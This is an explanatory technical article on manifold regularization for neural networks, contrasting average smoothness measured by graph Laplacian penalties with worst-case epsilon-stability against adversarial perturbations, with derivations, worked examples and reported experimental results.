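# Manifold regularization for neural networks: average smoothness and worst-case stability

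## What do smoothness on the data manifold and local stability mean?

Manifold regularization discourages a model from changing its output quickly between similar data points by adding a penalty to the training loss. The penalty measures how steeply the output varies along the manifold, the surface on which the data lie. *Manifold Regularization* (Belkin, Niyogi and Sindhwani, 2006) introduced the technique for problems with few labeled examples and many more unlabeled ones. Research on adversarial robustness began separately, with the discovery that tiny, deliberately chosen changes to an image can make a neural network misclassify it. The goal in both areas is a model whose output stays steady when the input changes slightly, so it is natural to try manifold regularization as a way to improve adversarial robustness. However, the two areas measure steadiness differently.

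### Classifiers and decision boundaries

An image classifier is a function whose input x is a list of D numbers, one for each colour value of each pixel. For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes such as aeroplane, cat and frog, D = 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072. The output is a list of scores f₁(x), f₂(x) and so on, one per class, and the predicted class c(x) is the class with the highest score. The ambient space is the set of all possible inputs. Almost all of these inputs look like static to a person, but the classifier still assigns a class to each one.

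A decision boundary is where the predicted class changes. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) define the boundary between classes i and j as the set of inputs at which fᵢ(x) = fⱼ(x). Crossing it changes the predicted class even if the scores hardly change.

Much of the theory concerns ReLU networks. Each layer of such a network multiplies its input by a matrix and adds a vector. Every layer except the last then applies the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, z), which replaces negative entries with zero. ReLU is linear on either side of zero, so the whole network is a continuous, piecewise linear function. Inputs with the same pattern of positive and non-positive units form a region on which the network has a constant slope, and these regions partition the input space, as *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU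 Networks* (2024) describes. The gradient at x therefore gives the exact slope throughout the region containing x, but the slope may be quite different in a neighboring region.

### The manifold assumption

The manifold assumption holds that real inputs lie on or near a surface M, the data manifold, whose dimension d is far smaller than D. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (Pope, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) repeats two observations that support this assumption. The first is that adjusting a photograph's contrast or brightness gives many nearby images that are also photographs. The second is that pixel values drawn at random almost never make a picture of anything.

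Pope and colleagues also estimated d from the distances between data points and their nearest neighbours. This works because, on a d-dimensional surface, the number of data points within a small distance r of a given point grows roughly in proportion to r^d. Using between 3 and 20 neighbours per point, they got estimates of 13 to 26 for CIFAR-10 and 26 to 43 for ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection with 150,528 values per image at the size they used. They checked the method on artificial images from a generator with only ten free inputs, and the estimates settled near ten.

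These figures are rough. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) applied eight estimators to the same 6,742 images of the handwritten digit 1. The estimates ranged from about 8 to about 85, though seven of the eight were below 16. A safe estimate for photographs is tens of dimensions, compared with thousands of pixel values, which is precise enough for the arguments about robustness.

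The word "manifold" is also used loosely. In mathematics, a manifold has the same dimension everywhere and no branching points. *Computing Diffusion Geometry* (2026) gives the letter Y as a counterexample, because it is one-dimensional but has a junction. *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data* (Brown et al., 2022) found that the estimated dimension differs from class to class, and concluded that images fit a union of several manifolds better than a single one. This matters for classification because, if the classes occupy separate pieces, a function can be constant along each piece and still tell the classes apart.

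### Tangent and normal directions

At a point x on M, the tangent directions run along the surface and form a space of dimension d. The normal directions are perpendicular to all of them and form a space of dimension D − d. *A Manifold View of Adversarial Risk* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) sets out this distinction formally. Changing the background colour of a photograph gives another plausible photograph, so it is roughly a move along M. Adding random static to the pixels is mostly a move off it. If d is 26 for CIFAR-10, the top of Pope and colleagues' range, each image has 26 independent tangent directions and 3,046 independent normal ones.

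Zhang and colleagues classify perturbations by the same split. An in-manifold perturbation moves x to another point of M, and a normal perturbation moves x only along a normal direction. Someone who can change pixels freely can use either kind or combine them.

### Adversarial examples and robust accuracy

Take an input x with correct class y. An adversarial example is an altered input x + δ for which c(x + δ) ≠ y, although δ is small. "Small" needs a norm and a limit, the perturbation radius ε. Two norms dominate the literature:

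$$\lVert\delta\rVert_2=\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}, \qquad \lVert\delta\rVert_\infty=\max_i|\delta_i|.$$

The ℓ2 ball of radius ε around x contains every input within straight-line distance ε of x. The ℓ∞ ball is a cube containing every input in which no single value differs from x by more than ε. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) set up *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard for comparing defences. For CIFAR-10, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, it fixes ε at 8/255 for ℓ∞ and 0.5 for ℓ2, and *VanillaBench* (2026) still sorts the leaderboard's models by these radii. Such limits are meant to be small enough that the true class stays the same throughout the ball.

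The size of a perturbation ball depends on its norm as well as its radius. The corners of the ℓ∞ ball at 8/255 lie at ℓ2 distance (8/255) × √3072 ≈ 1.74 from the centre, more than three times the ℓ2 limit. The ℓ2 ball of radius 0.5 includes images in which one colour value has shifted by half its full range, which exceeds the ℓ∞ limit. Neither ball contains the other, so robustness in one does not automatically give robustness in the other.

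Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs for which the classifier is correct at every point of the ball around the input. Computing it exactly is generally infeasible. Croce and colleagues note that for these balls the problem is NP-hard even for single-layer networks. In practice, researchers attack the model and count the inputs it still classifies correctly.

The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts at x or at a random point of the ball, computes how the loss L (a measure of how wrong the output is) changes with each input value, and moves every value a small step α in the direction that raises the loss. If the result has left the ball, the attack brings it back to the nearest point inside, an operation written Π. Then it repeats. For the ℓ∞ ball, one step is

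$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\big(x^t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(x^t,y)\big).$$

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses for each image clustered tightly, with no outliers, so they conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. They acknowledged that isolated points with much higher loss might still exist where gradient-based attacks don't find them. An attack therefore gives only an upper estimate of robust accuracy, because it may miss adversarial examples that exist. A lower estimate requires a certificate, which is a proof that no perturbation within the radius changes the network's answer. To reduce the risk that a weak attack misses adversarial examples, RobustBench uses AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks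 that includes two variants of PGD, and counts an input as robust only if all four fail.

Ordinary training provides almost no protection against adversarial perturbations. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) reports a normally trained CIFAR-10 network with 94.78% accuracy on unaltered images and 0% robust accuracy at ℓ∞ radius 8/255. Paiton and colleagues worked from the distances between 100 test images and the decision boundary. The accuracy of their normally trained network falls from 95.25% to 51.43% at ℓ2 radius 0.1, to 1.91% at 0.25, and to zero at 0.5. An ℓ2 change of 0.25, spread evenly over the image, alters each colour value by little more than one step on the usual scale from 0 to 255. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) finds that newer and larger models that combine images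 and text are still vulnerable to such changes. The usual remedy is adversarial training, which trains the network on perturbed inputs that an attack such as PGD generates against it during training.

### Average energy and ε-stability

Manifold regularization starts from an assumption about the world. Belkin and colleagues suppose that if two inputs are close together along M, the probabilities of their possible labels are similar. A good model should then vary gently along M, and the natural way to measure its variation is

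$$\int_{\mathcal M}\lVert\nabla_{\mathcal M} f(x)\rVert^2\,d\mu(x).$$

Here μ is the distribution of the data on M, and ∇_M f is the gradient along the manifold, which is the ordinary gradient of f without its normal part. If there are several class scores, their integrals are added. The result is the average energy, also called the Dirichlet energy. It is small when the scores change slowly in tangent directions at most places where data are common. Because M is not known exactly, the integral is estimated in practice from samples, using the graph Laplacian, a matrix built from similarities between data points.

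The second property comes from Jin and Rinard (2020), in *Manifold Regularization for Locally Stable Deep Neural Networks*. A classifier is ε-stable at x if

$$c(x')=c(x)\quad\text{for every } x' \text{ with } \lVert x'-x\rVert\le\varepsilon.$$

This definition does not depend on the correct label, so a classifier that labels an image of a cat as a dog everywhere in the ball is still ε-stable at that image.

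| | Average energy | ε-stability |
|---|---|---|
| Applies to | the whole data distribution | one input x |
| Points that count | points of M, weighted by how common they are | every point within ε of x, on M or off it |
| What it measures | slope of the scores in tangent directions | whether the predicted class changes |
| Result | one number, an average | yes or no, and a single exception makes it no |

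Jin and Rinard prove that a classifier is robust at x exactly when it is ε-stable at x and classifies x correctly. If the classifier gives the correct answer y everywhere in the ball around x, its answer never changes there, so it is stable, and it classifies x correctly because x is in the ball. Conversely, if its answer never changes within the ball and is y at x, the answer is y throughout the ball, so the classifier is robust.

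So robust accuracy is the share of inputs at which a model is both stable and correct, and it can be low because the model is unstable or because it is often wrong. A classifier that labels every input "frog" is ε-stable at every input for every ε, but with ten equally common classes, its accuracy and robust accuracy are both 10%. The network in Salvatore and colleagues' experiment classifies 94.78% of the images correctly, but its robust accuracy is zero, which means it is stable at none of those images.

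The split suggests that the ordinary loss can handle accuracy while a separate penalty handles stability, and Jin and Rinard adopt this as their working hypothesis. They argue that because stability does not depend on the label, it is a property of the function in relation to the data manifold, the kind of property that manifold regularization is meant to control. They also expect a gradient penalty to help because, if the full gradient of f is no larger than δ/ε anywhere in the ball around x, moving the input by at most ε changes the output by at most δ. Only the balls around realistic inputs matter, so they concentrate the penalty on the data.

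### Where the two properties come apart

In section 5 of the September 2020 version of their paper, Jin and Rinard describe smoothness, in the sense of the integral above, as "a global characteristic with average-case guarantees" and stability as "a local property with worst-case behavior". Even a very small average energy does not establish that the classifier is ε-stable at a particular image.

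Smoothness on the data manifold differs from local stability in two ways. First, the energy averages squared slopes over the whole distribution, while stability depends on the single worst point in one ball around x. Second, the energy includes only points of M and directions tangent to M, while the ball extends into all D dimensions, most of them normal to M. The two differences need separate treatment because a method that addresses one may not address the other.

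Papers in this literature use "global" in different senses. Jin and Rinard use it to mean summed over the whole distribution, which is why they can pair it with "average-case". In *Learning Globally Smooth Functions on Manifolds*, Cerviño, Chamon and colleagues (2022) call a function globally smooth when its squared gradient along M stays below a fixed bound ρ at every point of M, except perhaps on a set of probability zero. Equivalently, for differentiable functions, the outputs at two points of M never differ by more than √ρ times the distance between them along M. Cerviño and colleagues contrast this with ordinary manifold regularization, whose average can stay low despite a steep slope at some points if slopes elsewhere are gentle enough. A function with low average energy is therefore smooth in Jin and Rinard's global sense but may not be in Cerviño and colleagues' sense.

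## How does the graph Laplacian penalty work?

Belkin and colleagues estimate the average energy with a sum over pairs of data points. They work in semi-supervised learning, where only a few of the examples have labels. This setting is common because labels usually take more effort to collect than inputs.

Unlabeled points can help because they show where the data lie. Given only one positive and one negative example, the natural boundary is a straight line between them. If many unlabeled points form a ring around one of the examples, a circular boundary makes more sense, even without new labels. This inference depends on the assumption that nearby points on M tend to have the same label.

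### From data points to a graph

Suppose there are l labeled points and u unlabeled ones, n = l + u in all. Each point becomes a node in a graph, and each pair of nodes gets a weight that is large if the points are close together. A common choice is the Gaussian weight

$$W_{ij}=\exp\!\big(-\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^2/h^2\big),$$

where h is the bandwidth. (Belkin and colleagues write 4t instead of h².) The weight is 1 for identical points, 0.37 at distance h and about 0.0001 at distance 3h, so points much further apart than h count as unrelated. A simpler graph links each point to its k nearest neighbours with weight 1 and gives every other pair weight 0.

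Let D be the diagonal matrix whose entry D_ii is the sum of row i of W. (It has nothing to do with the ambient dimension, which is also written D.) The graph Laplacian is L = D − W. If **f** = (f₁, …, f_n) lists the model's outputs at the n points, then

$$\mathbf f^{\top}L\,\mathbf f=\sum_i D_{ii}f_i^2-\sum_{i,j}W_{ij}f_if_j=\tfrac12\sum_{i,j}W_{ij}(f_i-f_j)^2 .$$

The second equality follows from expanding the square on the right. Since W is symmetric, the f_i² terms and the f_j² terms each add up to ΣD_ii f_i², and the cross terms give −2ΣW_ij f_i f_j. Halving the total gives the middle expression. The ½ is there because the sum counts every pair twice. The 2006 paper omits this factor from its objective, which only changes the scale of the penalty.

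The penalty sums the squared differences in output between pairs of inputs, weighting each by how similar the two inputs are. It is never negative, and it is zero exactly when f is constant on every connected part of the graph. It does not use labels, so unlabeled points contribute in the same way as labeled ones.

### An example with four points

Take four points in a row. The first two are close together, the last two are close together, and there is a wide gap in the middle. Let the weights between neighbours be 1, 0.01 and 1, and let all other weights be zero. Then

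$$L=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1&0&0\\-1&1.01&-0.01&0\\0&-0.01&1.01&-1\\0&0&-1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \mathbf f^{\top}L\,\mathbf f=(f_1-f_2)^2+0.01\,(f_2-f_3)^2+(f_3-f_4)^2 .$$

The outputs (0, 0, 1, 1) change only across the gap, so their penalty is 0.01 × 1² = 0.01. The even ramp (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) has a penalty of 1/9 + 0.01/9 + 1/9 ≈ 0.223, about 22 times as much, even though it looks smoother. Putting the jump inside a cluster, as in (0, 1, 1, 1), gives a penalty of 1.

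If the end values are fixed at 0 and 1 and the middle two are free, the penalty is smallest when the outputs are about (0, 0.0098, 0.9902, 1), where it equals 1/102 ≈ 0.0098. This is almost the same as the sudden jump. A function can therefore have a low penalty and still change abruptly, provided it does so where there are few data. For a classifier this is usually desirable, because a gap between two clusters is a sensible place for a decision boundary.

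### The full objective

Belkin and colleagues choose the function f that minimises

$$\frac1l\sum_{i=1}^{l}V(x_i,y_i,f)\;+\;\gamma_A\lVert f\rVert_K^2\;+\;\frac{\gamma_I}{(l+u)^2}\,\mathbf f^{\top}L\,\mathbf f .$$

The first term measures how badly f fits the labeled points. With squared loss, V = (y − f(x))², the method is Laplacian regularized least squares (LapRLS). With hinge loss, V = max(0, 1 − y f(x)) for labels y = ±1, it is the Laplacian support vector machine (LapSVM). The hinge loss is zero when f(x) has the right sign and a magnitude of at least 1. Removing the graph term gives ordinary regularized least squares (RLS) and the ordinary support vector machine (SVM), respectively.

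The second term controls how complicated f is over the whole ambient space. It depends on a kernel K(x, x′), a fixed measure of similarity between any two inputs. A Gaussian kernel, for example, is a bump centred on x′. The candidate functions are weighted sums of such bumps and the limits of these sums, which together form a reproducing kernel Hilbert space. For a finite sum f = Σα_i K(x_i, ·), the squared norm ‖f‖²_K is ΣΣα_i α_j K(x_i, x_j). Raising the ambient weight γ_A pushes f towards a simpler function everywhere, including far from any data.

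The third term is the graph penalty. A larger intrinsic weight γ_I penalizes f more for differing between points that the graph links strongly. The divisor (l + u)² is the number of ordered pairs of points, so the term is an average over pairs.

Belkin and colleagues give two reasons for keeping the ambient term. First, a finite sample does not determine M, and the graph penalty constrains f only at n points, so the graph penalty alone leaves the problem ill-posed. Second, the manifold assumption may be wrong for a given data set, in which case ordinary smoothness in the ambient space might work better. They admit they have no good way to choose the two weights.

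Only the ambient term acts directly on f away from the data points, which matters for robustness. Belkin and colleagues consider smoothness in directions normal to M irrelevant to classification. That is reasonable if every future input lies on or near M, but an attacker's inputs need not lie there.

### Solving it

The objective ranges over an infinite-dimensional space of functions, but its minimiser has a simple form. The representer theorem in the 2006 paper states that

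$$f^*(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{l+u}\alpha_i\,K(x_i,x).$$

Any candidate f is a weighted sum of kernels centred on the data points, plus a remainder orthogonal to all of them. The remainder is zero at every data point, so it affects neither the loss nor the graph penalty. But a nonzero remainder increases ‖f‖_K, so the best f has none. Finding the best f therefore only requires finding the l + u kernel weights.

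For LapRLS, substituting this form into the objective gives a quadratic function of α, and setting its derivative to zero gives

$$\alpha^*=\Big(JK+\gamma_A l\,I+\frac{\gamma_I\,l}{(l+u)^2}\,LK\Big)^{-1}Y .$$

Here K is the matrix of kernel values between all pairs of points, I is the identity matrix, J is a diagonal matrix with ones for the labeled points and zeros for the rest, and Y lists the labels followed by u zeros. If γ_I = 0, the coefficients of the unlabeled points are zero and the formula reduces to ordinary regularized least squares. LapSVM has no such closed form, so it requires solving a quadratic optimisation problem in l variables and then a linear system in l + u unknowns.

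Because f* is defined for every x, the model can classify inputs that were not in the graph, whereas many earlier graph methods could only label their own nodes. However, the computation is slow for large datasets, because inverting a dense matrix of this size takes time proportional to (l + u)³. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, the matrix K alone has 2.5 billion entries. Bengio, in *Reassuring and Troubling Views on Graph-Based Semi-Supervised Learning*, also identified cubic training time as a problem and suggested using a subset of landmark examples. With deep networks, the penalty is computed on small batches, which avoids the large matrix.

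Belkin and colleagues illustrate the effect of γ_I with the two moons data set, which has 200 points in the plane forming two interlocking crescents, with one labeled point in each. They held γ_A at 0.03125 and set γ_I to 0, 0.01 and 1. At γ_I = 0 the method is an ordinary SVM, and the two labeled points alone determine its boundary, which cuts through the crescents. As γ_I rises, the boundary bends into the empty channel between them. This is a two-dimensional version of the four-point example, because a boundary through a crescent separates many strongly linked pairs, while one in the channel separates almost none.

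### From the sum to the average energy

The link between the graph penalty and the average energy comes from taking many points and a small bandwidth. Let p be the density of the data on M. For a fixed h and a growing sample, the average over pairs approaches a double integral:

$$\frac1{n^2}\,\mathbf f^{\top}L\,\mathbf f\;\longrightarrow\;\frac12\iint e^{-\lVert x-x'\rVert^2/h^2}\,\big(f(x)-f(x')\big)^2\,p(x)\,p(x')\,dx\,dx' .$$

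If h is small, only points x′ very close to x contribute. Near x the manifold is almost flat, p(x′) is almost equal to p(x), and f(x′) − f(x) is approximately the gradient ∇_M f(x) multiplied by the step from x to x′. The integral over x′ is then a standard Gaussian integral, which leaves

$$\frac{\pi^{d/2}h^{d+2}}{4}\int_{\mathcal M}\lVert\nabla_{\mathcal M}f(x)\rVert^2\,p(x)^2\,dx .$$

After division by the constant in front, this differs from the average energy only in weighting each point x by p(x)² instead of p(x). The average energy has the weight p(x) because dμ = p(x) dx. In the graph penalty, one factor of p arises because the sample contains more points where the data are dense, and the other because each of those points has more neighbours. If the data are uniform on M, the two integrals are proportional. Otherwise, the graph penalty penalizes slopes in sparse regions even less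 than the average energy does. Where the density is a tenth as high, a given slope adds a hundredth as much to the graph penalty per unit of volume.

Dividing each W_ij by √(D_ii D_jj) before building the Laplacian removes one factor of p, since D_ii is roughly proportional to the density at x_i. In their experiments, Belkin and colleagues instead use the normalized Laplacian D^(−1/2) L D^(−1/2), which compares f_i/√D_ii with f_j/√D_jj. This penalizes even a constant f if some points have more neighbours than others.

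Niyogi (2013), in *Manifold Regularization and Semi-supervised Learning*, restates a convergence theorem that he and Belkin had proved earlier. It concerns the Laplace–Beltrami operator Δ_M, for which

$$\int_{\mathcal M} f\,\Delta_{\mathcal M}f=\int_{\mathcal M}\lVert\nabla_{\mathcal M}f\rVert^2 .$$

The suitably scaled graph Laplacian, applied to f, approaches Δ_M f at each point under the following conditions:

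- M is smooth, bounded and closed up on itself, with no edge.
- The sample points are independent and uniform on M.
- f has three derivatives.
- h shrinks to zero, but slowly enough that n·h^(2(d+2)) still grows without limit. (Niyogi's text puts the exponent on the sample size instead, apparently a misprint.)

Niyogi also cites an extension to non-uniform data, where the limit is a density-weighted version of the operator. Other cited results show that the convergence is uniform over classes of functions whose derivatives satisfy suitable conditions, and that the eigenvalues and eigenfunctions of the graph Laplacian converge too. None of these results covers a function that gets rougher as the sample grows, which can happen when a function fitted to very few labels forms spikes at the labeled points.

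Photograph datasets are far from this limit. At d = 13, the bottom of Pope and colleagues' range for CIFAR-10, halving h while keeping the same number of neighbours requires about 2¹³ = 8,192 times as many images. The theorem's condition on h is even stricter. In practice, the bandwidth for such data has to stay large, so the penalty compares outputs at points some distance apart, which is a coarser measurement than the gradient. Bengio questioned how well graph-based models generalize when the manifold is high-dimensional.

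### How many labels does it save?

Belkin and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits, spoken letters and web pages. For comparison, they ran a transductive SVM, an older method that assigns provisional labels to the unlabeled points and keeps switching them to improve the fit. The table shows error rates as percentages.

| Task | Labeled / unlabeled | SVM | LapSVM | RLS | LapRLS | Transductive SVM |
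|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 10 classes | 50 / 1,957 | 23.6 | 12.7 | 23.6 | 12.7 | 26.5 |
| Spoken letters, 26 classes, unlabeled set | 52 / 1,508 | 28.6 | 24.5 | 28.3 | 24.1 | 46.6 |
| Spoken letters, 26 classes, new speakers | 52 / 1,508 | 36.9 | 33.7 | 36.3 | 33.3 | 43.3 |
| Web pages, 2 classes | 12 / 1,030 | 10.4 | 5.4 | 11.7 | 6.0 | 5.2 |

The graph term nearly halves the error on digits and web pages. The gain on spoken letters is only 3 to 4 percentage points, in an experiment where all the labels came from one speaker and the model had to extend them to other people's voices. The web-page result needs some caution because Belkin and colleagues chose the parameters using five of the 100 random splits they averaged over. The transductive SVM was slightly more accurate on the web pages but took more than ten times as long to train as LapSVM. All of these figures are for unaltered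 inputs, so they don't measure stability in a ball around each input.

A better smoothness penalty could in principle produce these gains even if M were unknown. Lafferty and Wasserman suggested in 2007 that manifold regularization offers no particular advantage, since classical methods can sometimes learn at a good rate from data on a manifold without much knowledge of it. Niyogi replied with a family of problems on which knowing M makes a decisive difference.

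In these problems the data lie on a circle bent into an unknown shape in the ambient space. Half of the circle is labeled +1 and the other half −1. A learner that is given the curve only has to find where the two halves meet. With l labeled examples, its expected error is at most 2√(3 log l / l), which goes to zero as l grows. If a learner has only the labeled examples, then for every l some bent circle in the family keeps the learner's expected error above a fixed constant.

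The proof constructs circles that differ only in tiny details. Each contains the same 2l segments in a row, and short links connect each segment to either the upper or the lower part of a loop. Segments linked to the upper part have the label +1, and the others have −1. A sample of l labeled points touches at most l segments and will probably miss the links because they are so short. The supervised learner can then only guess the labels of the l or more remaining segments. With enough unlabeled points, a learner can detect the links and follow the curve from one segment to the next.

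Niyogi turns this into an algorithm. It builds a graph Laplacian from the unlabeled points, computes its first two non-constant eigenfunctions (which approximate a sine and a cosine along the circle), and uses the labeled points only to find the best combination of the two. With unlimited unlabeled data, the algorithm's error also goes to zero at a rate of order √(log l / l).

The result shows that the advantage can be real, but it concerns only the hardest members of a family constructed to be difficult. If the circle is not allowed to bend too sharply or pass too close to itself, the supervised learner eventually catches up. Niyogi replies that the number of labels this takes can be made arbitrarily large. He also accepts that classical methods may work well if the manifold is unknown but fixed. Knowing the manifold helps only if the labels also vary slowly along it, which unlabeled data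 cannot confirm.

### Learning bounds from average smoothness

Researchers have also studied whether average smoothness is enough to make a function learnable. In classical bounds, learning a function with Lipschitz constant Λ on a d-dimensional cube to a fixed accuracy takes on the order of Λ^d examples. One steep spot can make Λ very large even if the function is almost flat elsewhere.

Ashlagi, Gottlieb and Kontorovich (2020), in *Functions with average smoothness*, replace the Lipschitz constant with an average. They define the slope at x as the steepest line from x to any other point,

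$$\Lambda_f(x)=\sup_{x'\neq x}\frac{|f(x)-f(x')|}{\lVert x-x'\rVert},$$

and then average it over the data distribution. The largest value of Λ_f(x) is the Lipschitz constant, so the average can never exceed it.

One of their examples closely resembles the four points above. The data are uniform on the interval from 0 to 1 except for an empty gap of width 2g in the middle, and f jumps from 0 to 1 across the gap. The Lipschitz constant is 1/(2g), while the average slope grows only like the logarithm of 1/g. For g = 0.001, they are 500 and about 11. For f(x) = √x on the same interval without a gap, the Lipschitz constant is infinite and the average slope is 2.

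Ashlagi and colleagues prove that the average slope can replace the Lipschitz constant in bounds on the gap between training error and true error, but with n examples their bound shrinks only as n^(−1/(8d)). *Near-optimal learning with average Hölder smoothness* (Hanneke, Kontorovich and Kornowski, 2023) improves this rate. With average slope at most Λ̄ and noise-free labels, about Λ̄^d/η^(d+1) examples are enough for an average error of η, ignoring logarithmic factors, and the paper proves that no algorithm can do substantially better on every such problem. For d = 10, the error falls as n^(−1/11) instead of n^(−1/80). With noisy labels the rate is n^(−1/12), but the paper's algorithm for that case is too slow to be practical. *Efficient Agnostic Learning with Average Smoothness* (2023) addresses efficient learning from noisy labels.

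These theorems don't apply directly to manifold regularization. The average slope takes the worst case at each point and then averages over points, while the graph penalty averages over pairs of points. Ashlagi and colleagues show that the bound fails when the slope is averaged over pairs. Consider functions on the interval from 0 to 1 that equal 1 at finitely many points and 0 everywhere else. Two points drawn at random almost surely both have the value 0, so the average slope over pairs is zero for every such function. Yet these functions can match any set of 0/1 labels on any finite sample, so a good fit to the sample is no evidence of a good fit elsewhere. Hanneke and colleagues add that the Sobolev norms, a related family of smoothness measures, cannot control the number of examples needed under general distributions. In manifold regularization, the ambient term has to rule out functions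 like those in the example.

Even where the bounds apply, they limit only average error. Ashlagi and colleagues' proof uses the fact that if the average slope is Λ̄, points with slope Λ̄/s or more have total probability at most s. The proof replaces f with a function that has Lipschitz constant Λ̄/s and agrees with f at all other points, allowing errors at the steep ones. These errors do little harm to ordinary accuracy because the steep points are rare, but an attacker can search for those points.

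### What happens when the graph is wrong

This depends on the graph linking the right points. In the four-point example, let the weight across the gap be w instead of 0.01. The jump then has penalty w and the ramp has penalty (2 + w)/9, so the jump has the lower penalty only if w is below 1/4. Widening the bandwidth raises w and can push it past that threshold. If the bandwidth is too narrow, the weights inside the clusters also approach zero, and the penalty hardly restricts f.

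Irrelevant input variables can do similar damage. Gaussian weights use the distance over all variables, so a pure noise variable changes which points count as neighbours. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured this in *S2MAM* on 200 artificial points whose class depended on two variables with values between 0 and 1. They used half of the points for training and labeled 5% of those in each class. LapSVM classified 88.9% of the test points correctly on the clean data, but only 56.0% after they added ten noise variables that varied over tens of units. A sparse SVM that used only the labeled points, and therefore no graph, did worse than LapSVM on the clean data (83.9%) but better on the noisy data (62.3%), so using the unlabeled data did harm once noise had distorted the graph. Ten noise variables on a much smaller scale, with standard deviation 1, still reduced LapSVM's accuracy to 60.3%.

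The paper's own method, S2MAM, learns which variables to keep. It gives each variable a probability of being used, draws a set using these probabilities, rebuilds the graph from that set and fits the model. It then adjusts the probabilities according to the loss on the labeled points. With the ten large noise variables, its accuracy fell only from 90.3% to 81.9%.

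## What changes when the penalty is applied to a deep network?

A deep network replaces the weighted sum of kernels with a function f(x; θ), where θ is the set of all the network's weights. The graph penalty has the same form, but minimising it is a different kind of problem.

For a kernel machine, the representer theorem reduces the search to one coefficient per data point. The objective is convex in these coefficients, so any local minimum is also a global minimum. The theorem does not apply to a deep network. The penalty is still convex in the network's outputs, but the outputs depend on the weights θ through several nonlinear layers. The objective is therefore not convex in θ, and gradient descent may reach different solutions from different starting weights.

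The nonlinear layers make the problem nonconvex, which giving up the kernel expansion would not do by itself. *Linear Manifold Regularization for Large Scale Semi-supervised Learning* (Sindhwani, Niyogi and colleagues, 2005) fits a linear function f(x) = wᵀx + b directly. The graph term becomes wᵀXᵀLXw, where X holds one data point per row, and the problem stays convex. With squared loss, w solves a linear system whose size is the number of input variables, so extra unlabeled points don't enlarge it.

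The ambient term changes as well. The kernel norm ‖f‖_K is a property of the function, but networks usually use weight decay instead, a penalty on the sum of squared weights. Jin and Rinard use it as their ambient term. Weight decay measures f less directly, because doubling one layer's weights and biases in a ReLU network and halving the next layer's weights changes the sum but leaves f unchanged. It is therefore only a loose substitute for the one term that acted directly on f away from the data.

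In return, training no longer requires inverting an n × n matrix, because each gradient step uses a small batch of data. The penalty can also be applied to a hidden layer, since every layer produces a vector for each input.

### Estimating the penalty from mini-batches

Suppose each step draws a batch B of b points at random from the n available. Any given pair of points is in the batch with probability b(b − 1)/(n(n − 1)). Dividing by this probability gives the estimate

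$$\frac{n(n-1)}{b(b-1)}\cdot\frac12\sum_{i,j\in B}W_{ij}\,\lVert f(x_i)-f(x_j)\rVert^2 ,$$

whose average over all possible batches is exactly the full penalty. The same holds for its gradient.

An estimate of the penalty can be right on average and still be nearly useless at each step. Thulasidasan, Bilmes and Kenyon (2016), in *Efficient Distributed Semi-Supervised Learning using Stochastic Regularization over Affinity Graphs*, trained on about a million short frames of speech, each linked to little more than ten neighbours. If each frame has ten neighbours, a random batch of 1,024 frames contains about five linked pairs out of 523,776. The formula multiplies their contribution by about 950,000, so the estimate depends heavily on which pairs are in the batch. With ten neighbours per image, a batch of 100 from the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images contains about one linked pair.

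Adding every point's neighbours to the batch would fix this, but Thulasidasan and colleagues found it too slow on graphics processors. They instead cut the graph into pieces with as few links as possible between them and built batches from the pieces. But each piece contains similar frames, mostly of one class, so its gradient is a biased estimate of the gradient over all the data (Thulasidasan and Bilmes, 2016, *Semi-Supervised Phone Classification using Deep Neural Networks and Stochastic Graph-Based Entropic Regularization*).

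They compromise by cutting the graph into much smaller pieces and combining randomly chosen ones into a "meta-batch". About 30% of a frame's neighbours are then in the same batch, compared with 0.1% under random sampling. At each step they add a second meta-batch, favouring those with many links to the first. On a network with one hidden layer, batches made from single large pieces gave the worst accuracy of the versions they compared. The full method beat training on labels alone except when all the data was labelled. Shrinking the pieces made the batches more varied and reduced the error at first, but eventually left too few neighbours in each batch for the penalty to help.

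The same difficulty arises in graph neural networks, which take a graph as input and pass information along its links. *Implicit Regularization of Mini-Batch Training in Graph Neural Networks* (2026) calls the effect of mini-batch noise on these networks' training objective an open question and analyses it for random node sampling.

A simpler solution is to sample linked pairs directly. Weston, Ratle and Collobert (2008), in *Deep Learning via Semi-Supervised Embedding*, alternate between gradient steps on a labeled example, a random pair of neighbours and a random pair treated as unrelated. Every penalty step then uses a real link, but the method still requires finding the neighbours beforehand.

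### Which layer should the penalty act on?

Weston and colleagues tried the penalty in three places: on the network's output, on a hidden layer, and on an auxiliary output layer that shares the network's earlier layers but has its own final weights. For two vectors f_i and f_j at the chosen place, their loss is

$$\begin{cases}\lVert f_i-f_j\rVert^2 & \text{if } i \text{ and } j \text{ are neighbours,}\\ \max\!\big(0,\;m-\lVert f_i-f_j\rVert^2\big) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

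The first line is the graph penalty with weights of 1. The second line pushes unrelated points apart until their squared distance reaches a margin m. Without the second line, a layer trained without a label loss could reduce the penalty to zero by mapping every input to the same point.

The penalty was tested on MNIST, a collection of 70,000 handwritten digits, with only a few of the labels. The table shows error rates as percentages.

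| Network and labels | No penalty | Output | Hidden layer | Auxiliary layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer, 100 labels | 25.81 | 17.05 | 16.86 | 17.17 |
| Two-layer, 3,000 labels | 6.04 | 3.59 | 6.02 | 4.93 |
| Convolutional, 100 labels | 22.98 | 11.73 | 7.75 | 7.87 |
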